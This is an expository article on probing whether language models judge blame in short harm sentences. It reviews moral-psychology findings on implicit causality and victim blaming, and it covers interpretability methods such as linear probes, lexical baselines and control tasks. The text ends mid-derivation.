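# Testing whether language models judge who is responsible in short sentences about harm

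## What a minimal-sentence probe of blame is

A minimal-sentence probe of blame tests whether a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, treats someone in a short sentence as blameworthy. The sentence has a subject, a verb, an object and almost no context, as in "Anna killed Mary". Researchers look for signs that the model treats Anna as blameworthy, either in its answers about her or in its internal activity as it reads. Psychologists used the format on people first, asking them to continue sentences such as "Bob murdered Amy because...".

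Suppose a model reads "Anna killed Mary" and answers that Anna is to blame. It may have identified Anna as the person who harmed Mary and judged her responsible. Or it may have reacted to "killed", a word that often appears near condemnation in ordinary text, and then named whoever came first. A response that depends only on the words, regardless of who did what to whom, is a lexical association, and on this sentence it gives the same answer as a judgement of Anna would. If the names are exchanged (a role swap), a model that follows the roles will answer "Mary", but so will a model that always names the first person. Separating role from word order therefore requires a further comparison.

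### Four meanings of a high score

Even if a model responds to the event and not just to the vocabulary, it could be detecting any of four things: that Mary's death is bad, that the killing was wrong, that Anna caused it, or that Anna deserves blame. "Anna killed Mary" distinguishes these poorly because all four hold on the usual reading, and other short sentences distinguish them better.

| Sentence | Bad event? | Wrong act? | Did the subject cause harm? | Is the subject blameworthy? |
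|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna killed Mary. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The flood killed Mary. | yes | no act at all | yes | no |
| The toddler broke the vase. | yes, mildly | no | yes | no |
| Anna killed the man who was strangling her. | yes | no | yes | hardly |
| Anna shot at Mary and missed. | nobody hurt | yes | no | yes, but less than for a hit |

The flood is the most important case for a probe. It replaces Anna as the subject of the sentence, with the same verb and the same victim, and it did cause the death. Yet people do not morally judge earthquakes or hurricanes, as Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe point out in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*. Blame needs an agent who can understand norms and adjust to them. On their account, a five-year-old meets that condition but a one-year-old does not, which is why the toddler is not blamed. The strangled woman meets it easily, but she has a justification.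 *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, gives a milder example of justification, in which a father hurts his daughter while pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

Malle's review sorts moral judgements by what they are about. People can call anything bad, including a broken leg or an unfunny joke, but they mostly reserve "wrong" for intentional actions. Blame is directed at a person and draws on more information than the other judgements: the outcome, who caused it, whether they did so intentionally, their reasons, and whether they could and should have prevented it. Malle also includes judgements that something is permitted or forbidden, but people typically make these about acts that nobody has performed yet. In this scheme, judging that someone caused an outcome is part of blaming them but is not itself a moral judgement.

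The difference between wrongness and blame is less obvious, and the best evidence for it is experimental. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) starts with two drunk drivers who lose control on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while Peter hits a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their conduct seems equally wrong. Cushman then wrote scenarios that independently varied whether the agent believed she would cause harm, whether she wanted to, and whether harm followed. In one scenario, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner's hand either burns or does not. One group of participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another rated how much blame the agent deserved. The consequence accounted for 3% of the variability in the wrongness ratings and 22% in the blame ratings. A later review, *Mental states* (Kupfer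 et al., 2026), also treats wrongness, blame and punishment as judgements that weigh mental states and outcomes differently.

Not every study finds the gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy". Malle cites two in which ratings of these and several related terms were nearly the same, and suggests that the design may have made them more similar, since participants rated completed actions and used scales throughout. *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) also reports that moral judgements can alter causal ones, so "Anna caused it" and "Anna is to blame" are not fully independent even in human answers. This is a manageable problem for a probe of models. Confusing "wrong" with "blameworthy" may matter little on ordinary items, but confusing either with "bad" defeats the purpose of the probe, because a model can get "bad" from the verb.

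The wording of the test can also be ambiguous. "Who is to blame?" can be a plain question about causes, and English speakers blame deaths on hurricanes; Malle excludes both uses from the psychology of blame. "Responsible" is more ambiguous still. It can mean that someone caused a thing, had a duty, was capable of moral choice or deserves blame, so Malle and colleagues drop the word from their model. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) keep it but define it in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. They define responsibility as the extent to which an agent is accountable for an event, given causal involvement, control, and mitigating factors such as coercion. Blame adds a judgment about whether the agent deserves moral criticism after considering justifications and excuses. For a probe, attributing responsibility has to mean treating a particular party as answerable for a harm, which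 goes beyond judging the harm bad or naming its cause.

### Agent, patient and four kinds of harm

The agent is the one who does the action, and the patient is the one it happens to. These roles stay the same when the grammar changes. In "Mary was killed by Anna", Mary is the subject, but Anna is still the agent. Linguists treat the roles as part of a verb's meaning. *Moral Values Reveal the Causality Implicit in Verb Meaning* (Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues, 2020) describes a classification in which the agent has a "cause" property and acts intentionally or consciously, while the patient only undergoes a change, such as from alive to dead. Dyadic morality, a theory in moral psychology, uses the same pattern of an agent harming a patient as its template for immorality. A model that has learned what "kill" means has therefore learned who the cause is, and could name Anna correctly from that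 alone. This would take more than word association, but it would not amount to a judgment of blame.

Killing, abuse, betrayal and neglect all fit the frame "Anna ___ Mary", and this makes them look more alike than they are.

The result of a killing can be stated without moral vocabulary, but the verb "abuse" already condemns the act. "Anna justifiably killed the man" is a normal sentence, while "Anna justifiably abused the man" barely makes sense, so a researcher cannot write a justified case of "abused" to separate the deed from the condemnation. "Betrayed" implies a relationship that the sentence doesn't mention, because Anna can betray Mary only if Mary had some claim on her trust or loyalty. A researcher also cannot compare Anna with a flood in this case, because floods do not betray people.

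Unlike the other verbs, "neglected" describes an omission. "Anna neglected Mary" has the grammar of an action, but it reports that Anna failed to do something and presupposes that she had a duty to do it. People do accept omissions as causes. Malle and colleagues give the example of an owner who lets his pit bull roam a park, where it bites a child. In their model, people decide whether to blame someone for an unintended failure by asking whether the person should have prevented the harm and whether she could have. Still, most people seem to see a weaker causal link when someone fails to act. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge killing worse than letting die, and that the difference between acting and omitting affects moral judgement primarily through the attribution of cause. If a model scores "neglected" below "killed", this could be because the word is milder, the harm is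 less or the causal link is weaker, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

An excuse for neglect can also increase blame. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments with 6,181 participants, which found that under ordinary circumstances people who attributed a failure to forgetting received more blame for it. A test designer who expects "she forgot" to lower a sentence's blame score would therefore be predicting the opposite of human judgement.

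### Four ways to read the model

The most direct method uses next-word probabilities. The researcher gives the model an unfinished text, say "Anna killed Mary. The person to blame is", and compares the probabilities of the two names, usually as a difference of logarithms:

score = log P("Anna") − log P("Mary")

A positive score means the model favours Anna. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses prompts of this type, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", where the next word might be "justified" or "wrong". The method gives a graded preference and works on models not trained to answer questions, but it cannot show what the preference is based on. The word "morally" itself cues a moral answer, whatever precedes it, so Liga and colleagues ran every prompt with and without it.

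A researcher can also ask the model explicitly. Yu and colleagues ask to what extent a person should be held responsible, and separately to what extent that person should be blamed, allowing the answers "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Only this method names the concept under test, and the answers are easy to compare with human ones. However, the answers may change when the question changes, and they give no direct evidence of how the model reached them.

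The other two methods look inside. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers turns every word into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a label. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any total to the range from 0 to 1. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained such probes to distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman". High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain something that separates the two groups, but not that the difference is a moral one. A classifier given only the words of those pairs, without the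 hidden states, reached an accuracy of 0.86. That figure is the lexical floor, and only accuracy above it should count in a probe's favor.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information when it answers. Testing that requires changing the model's internal state. Yu and colleagues push the hidden state along the direction that a probe has learned and check whether the judgement rises or falls, using an equally strong push in a random direction as a control. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two matched sentences, such as "Anna killed Mary" and "Anna hugged Mary", copies the output of one internal component from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. If it changes a lot, the component carries information that distinguishes the two sentences and affects the answer.

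What the component carries depends entirely on how the two sentences differ. Killing differs from hugging in harm, wrongness, blame and the verb itself, so a component that carried any one of these would pass the patching test. Liga and colleagues found that the components that moved moral answers in their 14 models had much the same effect on phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue. Of the four methods, patching therefore gives the strongest evidence that a component matters, but it is no better than the others at showing what the component represents.

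### Why the sentences are so short, and what that costs

Researchers use bare sentences mostly because they are easier to control. Two sentences that differ in a single word or phrase form a minimal pair, and any difference in the model's response must come from that edit. A two-hundred-word story has many more places for an unintended clue. Copying activity from one run into another position by position also requires two texts with the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Liga and colleagues built every pair to meet this requirement in all of their models. Three-word sentences make this easy, and they are quick to write in large numbers. Reblitz-Richardson drew 240 pairs from a stock of 1,200 and ran all the experiments on one laptop.

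A minimal sentence leaves out most of what people consider when they blame someone. "Anna killed Mary" supplies the first two steps in the model of Malle and colleagues, a bad event and an agent who caused it. Readers will probably assume that Anna acted intentionally, but the sentence doesn't give her reasons or indicate whether she could have acted otherwise. It also doesn't state what she believed or wanted, which together accounted for 63% of the variability in Cushman's blame ratings, though the exact share depends on how those scenarios were built. Mental states still play a part in the judgement when the sentence omits them. Young and Tsoi (2013), in *When Mental States Matter, When They Don't*, list missing information among the cases where mental states only appear at first to matter less.

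Yu and colleagues use longer scenarios partly to include this material. In one, a general orders artillery practice on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and picks that building anyway. The soldier knows too, and fires. All three contribute to the same injuries, but they differ in knowledge, freedom and rank, and the sentence "The soldier injured the workers" leaves those differences out.

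People fill such gaps in different ways. Niemi and colleagues note that one person may read "A killed B" as a crime, while another may read it as a duty, imagining that a superior ordered A to kill a traitor. A model that answers "Anna" to the bare sentence is therefore giving a default judgment, made without further context. A model that replied "it depends why she did it" would arguably have understood blame better, but a forced choice between two names doesn't allow that answer.

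## How people answer "Amy killed Bob because..."

Psychologists have also measured how much people differ in their default readings of a bare sentence about harm. In *Implicit measurement of motivated causal attribution*, Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2016) showed participants sentences that stopped after "because", such as "Amy killed Bob because", and asked them to choose whether "he" or "she" would come next. Choosing "she" suggests that the explanation lies with Amy, while "he" suggests that it lies with Bob.

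Linguists had long used this task to study verbs. Most people expect "John frightened Amy because" to continue with something about John, perhaps that he was carrying a gun. They expect "John feared Amy because" to continue with something about Amy, perhaps her bad temper. The grammar is the same, so the difference comes from the verb. A verb's tendency to make people look for the cause in its subject or its object is called implicit causality. Niemi and colleagues used the task to compare people instead of verbs. They hoped a quick choice between two pronouns would reveal opinions about victims that people might not state openly.

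### The experiment and its three findings

The researchers recruited 459 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each 24 sentences. Twelve had verbs of harm or force, and twelve had filler verbs such as "praised". Half of the participants read only about men acting on women, and the other half only about women acting on men.

Afterwards the participants saw the same events without "because" and answered five questions about each, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two questions measured the agent's contribution: whether someone else would have done this to the patient, and whether the agent would have done it to someone else. Three measured the patient's contribution: whether the patient had control over the event, let it happen, or possibly deserved it.

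| Verb | Chose the patient | Agent's contribution | Patient's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| killed | 53% | 67 | 20 |
| stabbed | 50% | 66 | 22 |
| raped | 30% | 70 | 16 |
| robbed | 26% | 66 | 20 |
| tempted | 31% | 53 | 55 |
| punished (filler) | 74% | 57 | 44 |
| praised (filler) | 85% | 49 | 64 |
| impressed (filler) | 20% | 53 | 59 |

After "killed", slightly more than half of the participants chose the victim. Across all twelve harm verbs, an average of 39% did, so the agent was the more common choice.

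The first finding was that people who chose victims more often also explicitly rated victims as contributing more and agents as contributing less. The two ratings together accounted for 13% of the variation in choices on the harm verbs. This link is modest, and the design may have inflated it, because participants rated the events just after choosing the pronouns and may have wanted to be consistent. One of the three questions about victims is also about whether they deserved the harm, so the victim rating is partly a moral judgment.

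The second finding was that people's choices varied with their moral values. Psychologists distinguish "individualizing" values, which are care and fairness, from "binding" values, which are loyalty to the group, respect for authority and purity. *When and Why We See Victims as Responsible* (Niemi and Young, 2016) found that people with stronger binding values attributed more responsibility to victims. In the pronoun task, they also chose the victim of a harm verb more often (r = 0.29), whether the victim was a man or a woman. For filler verbs, the correlation was not significant (r = 0.07). Individualizing values made no difference.

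Hostile sexism, meaning antagonism toward women and their pursuit of equality, had a narrower effect. It predicted choosing the victim when men harmed women (r = 0.44) but not when women harmed men (r = 0.05). Each additional point of hostile sexism nearly doubled the odds of answering "she" after "Bob killed Amy because", but had no reliable effect on answers to "Amy killed Bob because". This is the hardest of the three findings to attribute to the particular verbs, since both halves of the experiment used the same ones.

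Two further samples, of 788 and 249 people, reproduced the results for binding values and sexism, although the correlation with binding values fell to 0.14 in the larger one. The 2020 paper by Niemi and colleagues has samples of the same three sizes, so it is apparently a fuller analysis of the same data rather than an independent confirmation. It did not cover sexism. Its statistical model allowed for differences between participants and between verbs. A one-unit rise in binding values multiplied the odds of choosing the victim of a harm verb by 1.50, 1.64 and 1.25 in the three samples. The link remained after controlling for politics, gender and religiosity. For neutral verbs, the multipliers were between 1.08 and 1.11. None was statistically significant, but two were close, so people with strong binding values may also have a slight general preference for the object of a sentence.

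### Naming a cause without blaming anyone

Participants who continued "Bob killed Amy because" with "she" rated the likelihood that Amy deserved it at 26 out of 100 on average, compared with 20 among those who chose "he". The difference is in the expected direction, but both averages are well below 50, the point marked "unsure". The 53% for "killed" therefore does not mean that half of the participants blamed a murder victim.

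Niemi and colleagues use the killing of Caesar to show that one death can have many causes. We might say Brutus killed Caesar because he despised him, while Brutus would say he did it because Caesar was ambitious. Someone who thinks Brutus is a murderer can still accept that Caesar's ambition was Brutus's motive. Likewise, when the victim is a woman, "because she" may introduce the killer's reason, such as "because she had seen his face", which doesn't make her guilty of anything.

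The differences between verbs support this reading. "Killed" and "robbed" have the same patient rating, 20, yet participants chose the victim twice as often after "killed". This may be because robbers usually rob for money, whereas a killing calls for a motive that involves the particular person killed. "Tempted" has a higher patient rating, 55, but only 31% chose the patient. Over all twelve harm verbs in the 2016 data, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.4. Twelve verbs are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but there is no sign of the positive relationship that appeared across people. Niemi and colleagues likewise found that the agent ratings did not follow the pronoun choices verb by verb, and that the link appeared only when they averaged each person's choices over the harm verbs.

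So a single pronoun choice is poor evidence of blame, but a person's average over many sentences provides some. In the 2020 analysis, people who chose victims more often also rated victims of rape, strangling and stabbing as more "contaminated", with correlations of 0.27, 0.16 and 0.20 in the three samples. An innocent interest in motives wouldn't explain such a negative view of victims.

Marking a language model right only when it chooses the agent after "killed... because" would count about half of human answers as wrong. Choosing the victim also doesn't show that the model blames the victim. Researchers have to ask about blame separately and compare the model's answer with people's answers to the same question.

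### Is immorality always an agent harming a patient?

The theory of dyadic morality predicts more agreement than Niemi and colleagues found. Gray, Young and Waytz set out the theory in 2012, arguing that people understand all immoral acts through one template, an agent harming a patient. According to the theory, when people condemn something, they look for a victim and then attribute both the cause and the blame to the perpetrator. The natural answer to "Amy killed Bob because" would then be Amy.

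Niemi and colleagues, including Liane Young, who helped develop the theory, object that the template fits some moral values better than others. Care and fairness prohibit harming anyone, so they match it well. Binding values sometimes require harm, as when a family kills a member for dishonouring it. They can also blur the two roles, since people who judge by purity may see a rape victim as tainted and therefore as a party to the violation. If so, the template describes the moral outlook of some people rather than the structure of moral judgement in general.

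The findings challenge the theory less than this suggests. Participants chose the agent for most harm verbs and rated agents as contributing far more than victims. A defender of the theory can also reply that people share the template but disagree about who fits the roles. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, a set of twelve studies published in 2026, explains political disagreement about morality this way, attributing it to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to being victimised.

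A reader of "Amy killed Bob" can imagine that Bob had attacked Amy earlier, which would make him the first to do harm. "Punished" implies an earlier offense by the patient, and 74% of participants chose the patient after it. Niemi and colleagues suggest that people with strong binding values may read other harm verbs as deserved punishment too. Their data can't confirm this, because participants only picked a pronoun and didn't finish the sentence. The sexism result doesn't settle the question either, since people hostile to women may more readily imagine that a woman provoked the harm. The obvious next experiment is to have participants finish the sentences.

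### How grammar alone shifts blame

Besides the reader's values, the phrasing of the sentence affects these judgements, even when the facts stay the same. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky (2011), participants read that a Mrs. Smith reached for a napkin and either "she toppled the candle" or "the candle toppled". Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, report that readers of the "she toppled" version assigned her more blame and financial liability, and that a later study replicated the result.

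Those two sentences differ in whether they mention an agent. With victims of violence, changing only the grammatical subject seems to be enough to affect how people assign responsibility. In The New York Times' *Who Blames the Victim?* (2016), Niemi and Young explained that they described sexual assaults mostly with sentences such as "Dan forced Lisa" or mostly with ones such as "Lisa was forced by Dan". *The impact of the #MeToo movement on language at court* describes an experiment of this design, in which the victim or the perpetrator was the subject of about 75% of the sentences. Readers were more likely to shift some responsibility to the victim when she was usually the subject. Niemi told Live Science in *Blaming the Victim* that the effect of language was small.

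More recent experiments used sentences that presented victims as agentic, meaning as the ones acting. For a master's thesis, *Survivors as Agents*, Bonagura (2024) first analysed 1,738 sentences from 494 US news articles. The more liberal the outlet, the more its sentences presented survivors of assault as more agentic than perpetrators. In two experiments with 1,238 participants, people who read sentences with agentic survivors then found survivors more responsible and perpetrators more likable. In the journal version, *Survivors as Agents* (2026), Bonagura and colleagues report a narrower main result, that men who read such sentences blamed perpetrators less. The effect may therefore depend on who is reading.

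The evidence from Petersen and Almor is weaker still. Their 122 participants, all students, read about "Dr. AI", a program whose dangerous health advice put many people in hospital. One version presented the program as the agent and the other as an instrument. Average responsibility ratings did not differ between the versions. In a more detailed analysis, participants with little experience of AI held the program more responsible when it was the agent (p = 0.032), while experienced participants did not. The company was rated less responsible in the agent version. The study used only one story about one fictional program, and its main result depends on splitting participants by experience.

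Together, these studies make it likely that grammar slightly affects how much blame at least some readers assign. This complicates a common test of models, in which the researcher rewrites "Anna killed Mary" as "Mary was killed by Anna" and expects the same score. A model that blames Anna slightly less in the second version may only be doing what people do. Researchers should decide before scoring whether they want models to copy people in this way. However, the human data give no reason to accept a model switching its answer to Mary.

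### The same task for language models

Language models suit this task well, since predicting the next word is what they are trained to do. The early studies measured surprisal, a number that rises as a word becomes less probable:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | the text so far)

If a model has learned the implicit causality of "feared", "she" should have lower surprisal than "he" after "John feared Amy because". *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020) reported mixed effects across three kinds of model, but Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, found lower surprisal for pronouns that matched the verb's bias. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot, chose the object more often after verbs like "fear" than after verbs like "scare",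 as people do.

*John praised Mary because he?* (2021) is the most useful of the older studies for studying blame. It tested three types of model on sentences that also stated a cause explicitly, and found that the models tended to rely on lexical patterns rather than the stated cause. A model can therefore pass the scare/fear test through the kind of lexical association that a probe of blame has to exclude.

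Results from newer models are not much more stable. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) tested GPT-4o and several LLaMA models by asking them about the sentences in different ways. Every model showed the verb effect with at least one type of question, but its strength varied with the model and the question. Most models came closest to human answers on yes-or-no questions. People's answers also depend on the task. Their preference for the subject differs between continuing a sentence and interpreting a pronoun already in it, by 16.8% for subject-biased verbs and 35.2% for object-biased ones.

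*HLB* (2024) and *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) both build the task into benchmarks. However, GPT-4o is several generations old, and no published study appears to have given a current model the harm verbs of Niemi and colleagues and compared its choices with their results, so we don't know whether today's models split on "killed" as people do.

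Anyone who runs that study will have to deal with the pronouns themselves. In the 2020 experiments, two of the models preferred "he" and one preferred "she", whatever the verb. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) found that a pronoun earlier in the text also changes which one a model produces next, with a larger effect for feminine pronouns. Each sentence should therefore go to the model in a fresh context, and in both gender arrangements. If s is log P("she") − log P("he") after "because", two simple averages separate the preferences:

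preference for the agent = ½ [s(Amy killed Bob) − s(Bob killed Amy)]

preference for "she" = ½ [s(Amy killed Bob) + s(Bob killed Amy)]

Suppose that s is 0.2 for "Amy killed Bob because" and 1.0 for "Bob killed Amy because". Judging by the first sentence alone, the model seems to pick the killer. But the averages are −0.4 for the agent and 0.6 for "she", so the model leans toward the victim and strongly favors "she".

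The second number could reflect either a general habit with pronouns or a tendency to see women as the cause of violence. Running the same calculation on neutral verbs helps to distinguish the two, since a general habit should appear there too. On average, people lean toward choosing the man instead. In all three samples of Niemi and colleagues, participants were more likely to choose the man when the verb described harm.

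## Telling "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman"

A model's choice of pronoun gives little evidence of how the model arrived at it. Other researchers have looked for moral judgements in the numbers a model computes while producing its output. The earliest of these studies scored short phrases such as "kill people".

### Scoring "kill people" and "kill time"

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. In 2019, Jentzsch and colleagues used embeddings to build the Moral Choice Machine. It takes a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and two opposite answers, and calculates which answer lies closer to the question:

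score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A negative score means "No, you should not" is closer. The method averages the score over ten question-and-answer templates so that the result does not depend on a single wording.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, rebuilt the machine on BERT, an early language model from Google. They compared its scores with another number computed from text, not with human ratings. That number measures whether a verb is more strongly associated with a list of positive words or a list of negative ones. The correlation was 0.88, up from 0.73 with an older embedding model. The verbs came from the two extremes of a positive-to-negative ranking, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The result is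 weak evidence of moral judgement, because a probe of blame has to rule out that its scores only reflect word associations.

The comparison with people came two years later. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced the two answers with a single "moral direction". They embedded questions such as "Should I lie?" for a selection of positive, neutral and negative verbs, and then found the line along which these embeddings varied most. If m is that line and u is the embedding of a new phrase, the phrase's score is its position along the line:

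score = u · m

The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. They also asked 29 students and 234 online participants 117 yes-or-no questions of the same kind. BERT's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' answers at 0.79.

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
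| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The most impressive result is that "killing time" and "killing people" have scores of opposite sign, which shows that BERT's score doesn't depend on the verb alone. The result for the gun is less encouraging, because adding "to defend myself" made both groups of people more accepting but lowered BERT's score, perhaps because "defend" is another word associated with violence. A method that treats a justification as making an act worse would be a poor measure of blame.

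The direction also depends on the choice of verbs. With the selected verbs, it accounted for about 26% of the variation among the embeddings. When Schramowski and colleagues drew verbs at random, the figure fell to about 15%, and the scores correlated at best moderately with human answers. So the method works when researchers start with verbs they already know to be good or bad.

Even perfect agreement with people would have told us little about blame. Whether "I" should do something is a question about permission, and in Malle's scheme permission usually concerns acts nobody has performed yet. The agent is also always "I", so there is nobody else for the model to blame.

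### One changed word

Reblitz-Richardson's 240 sentence pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", describe completed acts by one person toward another. There are 40 pairs for each of the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The two sentences in each pair differ by one word. The first is labeled "moral", which here means that it has moral content, not that the act is good. The second is labeled "neutral".

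Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the 1,200 candidate pairs from handwritten examples, according to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a follow-up that uses the same 240 pairs to compare moral foundations. Automatic filters then removed unsuitable pairs. In an earlier version, some of the "neutral" sentences had moral content, and the results for liberty were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed those sentences.

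The main experiment used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, which also released copies saved during training. Reblitz-Richardson tested 37 of these checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps from 0 to 36,000. At each of the model's 16 layers, the experiment averaged the hidden states of all the words in a sentence into one list of 2,048 numbers per layer. Reblitz-Richardson then trained a linear probe on 192 of the pairs to separate moral from neutral sentences, and tested it on the other 48.

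Before any training, the average accuracy across layers was 0.59. It passed 0.70 by step 1,000, reached about 0.94 by step 4,000 and ended at 0.960. Taken alone, these numbers suggest that the model learns to recognise moral content very early and almost perfectly.

Reblitz-Richardson measured a lexical floor of 0.86 with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in each sentence, gives rarer words more weight and ignores their order. The hidden states still scored below this floor at step 1,000, which the paper gives as the onset of moral encoding, but were ten percentage points above it by the end of training.

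Those ten points could come from similarities between words. A bag-of-words classifier has nothing to go on when a test sentence contains a verb that never appeared in training. As an illustration, suppose it is always right about familiar verbs and guesses on the rest. If f is the share of sentences with familiar verbs, then

f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.86, so f = 0.72

The probe could then reach 0.96 by classifying 86% of the unfamiliar verbs correctly. This wouldn't require any moral judgement. If "deceived" and "betrayed" have similar hidden states because they occur in similar texts, a probe trained on one will usually classify the other correctly.

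Reblitz-Richardson accepts much of this criticism, and says the early onset measures how quickly "moralized vocabulary becomes linearly separable from neutral vocabulary". A result in the follow-up fits the same interpretation. A separate probe for authority was right on every test sentence at all 16 layers, including the first, where the model has had little chance to combine words. That test had only 16 sentences, so the perfect score is less precise than it looks.

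### Could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

Because a probe is itself trained, it can succeed by memorising which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Researchers give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned random labels, so any success on this control task comes from the probe. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

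selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that could learn to label "walk" as a verb just by associating the word with the label, without using anything the model encodes about grammar. The paper therefore assigns each word a random part of speech and measures how well the probe learns those assignments too.

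For the moral pairs, a researcher could randomly assign each verb to one of two groups, so that "betrayed" and "robbed" might get different labels. Memorisation is a serious possibility because the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 384 training sentences. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 2,049 points in almost any arrangement, however they are labelled. The probe can therefore fit the training sentences perfectly even with random labels, so only its accuracy on the test sentences is informative. It can reuse what it memorised if the test verbs also appear in training, but should do no better than chance on new verbs.

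Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than more complex probes with similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer them. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that Hewitt and Liang's control task gives "love" one fixed label, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy on the control task is then pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the real task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly one can describe the labels given the hidden states, which accounts for how much effort the probe needs. Reblitz-Richardson cites all three papers but reports no control task for the moral pairs.

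Even high selectivity would not show that the probe detects moral content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property in question. But a probe that responds only to whether a verb is unpleasant would also have high selectivity, because it would do well on the real labels and no better than chance on random labels for new verbs. The control task rules out memorisation by the probe, but it doesn't distinguish moral content from other differences between the two groups of verbs.

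### Keeping the verb the same

To test for more than vocabulary, Reblitz-Richardson wrote a second set of 200 pairs. The sentences in each pair share a main verb and differ in one or two milder words. They are labeled moral and immoral instead of moral and neutral, so this set comes closer to testing whether a model recognizes that an act is wrong.

| Construction (50 pairs each) | Example | Accuracy from words alone |
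|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| "Role reversal" | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

The two halves of each pair share at least 60% of their content words, and neither contains any of 47 strong words such as "murder" or "torture". Meeting these requirements took about five rounds of rewriting. The lexical floor for the whole set is 0.63, compared with 0.86 for the first set.

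During early training, the probe's average accuracy on these pairs passed 0.70 at step 5,000 and levelled off at about 0.77. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the delay as part of a gradient in which models learn moral vocabulary first and the moral meaning of word combinations later. Two other sets of pairs make the timing hard to interpret. Pairs that differ in sentiment, with a floor of 0.80, passed 0.70 at step 2,000, and pairs that differ in grammaticality, with a floor of 0.59, passed it at step 6,000. All four sets passed 0.70 in order of how easy they were to separate by words alone. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that the timing can't show whether the ability develops later or the items are just harder.

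Its main evidence is a transfer test on the finished model, trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens. The probe learned from three of the constructions and then classified the fourth, which shares almost none of the changed words with the others. Its average accuracy was 0.848, nearly the same as the 0.858 it reached after training on every construction. A bag-of-words classifier reached 0.598 on the same test.

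Accuracy on the four constructions ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. Each had only 100 test sentences, so the standard error is about four points and the differences between constructions may be due to chance. The 25-point gap between the probe and the bag of words is too large to be chance. The gap also comes from training, because the same transfer test gave only 0.55 on the untrained model. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model's encoding is "compositional", meaning that it depends on how the words combine and not on which words are present.

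### Do pleasant and unpleasant words explain the transfer?

The bag-of-words classifier is a weak baseline for this test. It treats every word as a separate symbol, so learning that "humiliate" marks an immoral sentence provides no information about "guilty". When the fourth construction introduces new words, the classifier can do little better than guess.

A fairer baseline would include information about which words are pleasant. Static word embeddings provide this because they give each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the sentence, and words with similar uses get similar lists. None of the papers tests this baseline or raises this objection to the transfer test. The objection is an inference from the example pairs in the appendix.

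Suppose a researcher replaces each word with its static embedding v, averages over the n words of the sentence and trains a linear classifier with weights w. For a pair that differs only in "protect" and "humiliate", the difference between the two scores is

w · (v(protect) − v(humiliate)) / n

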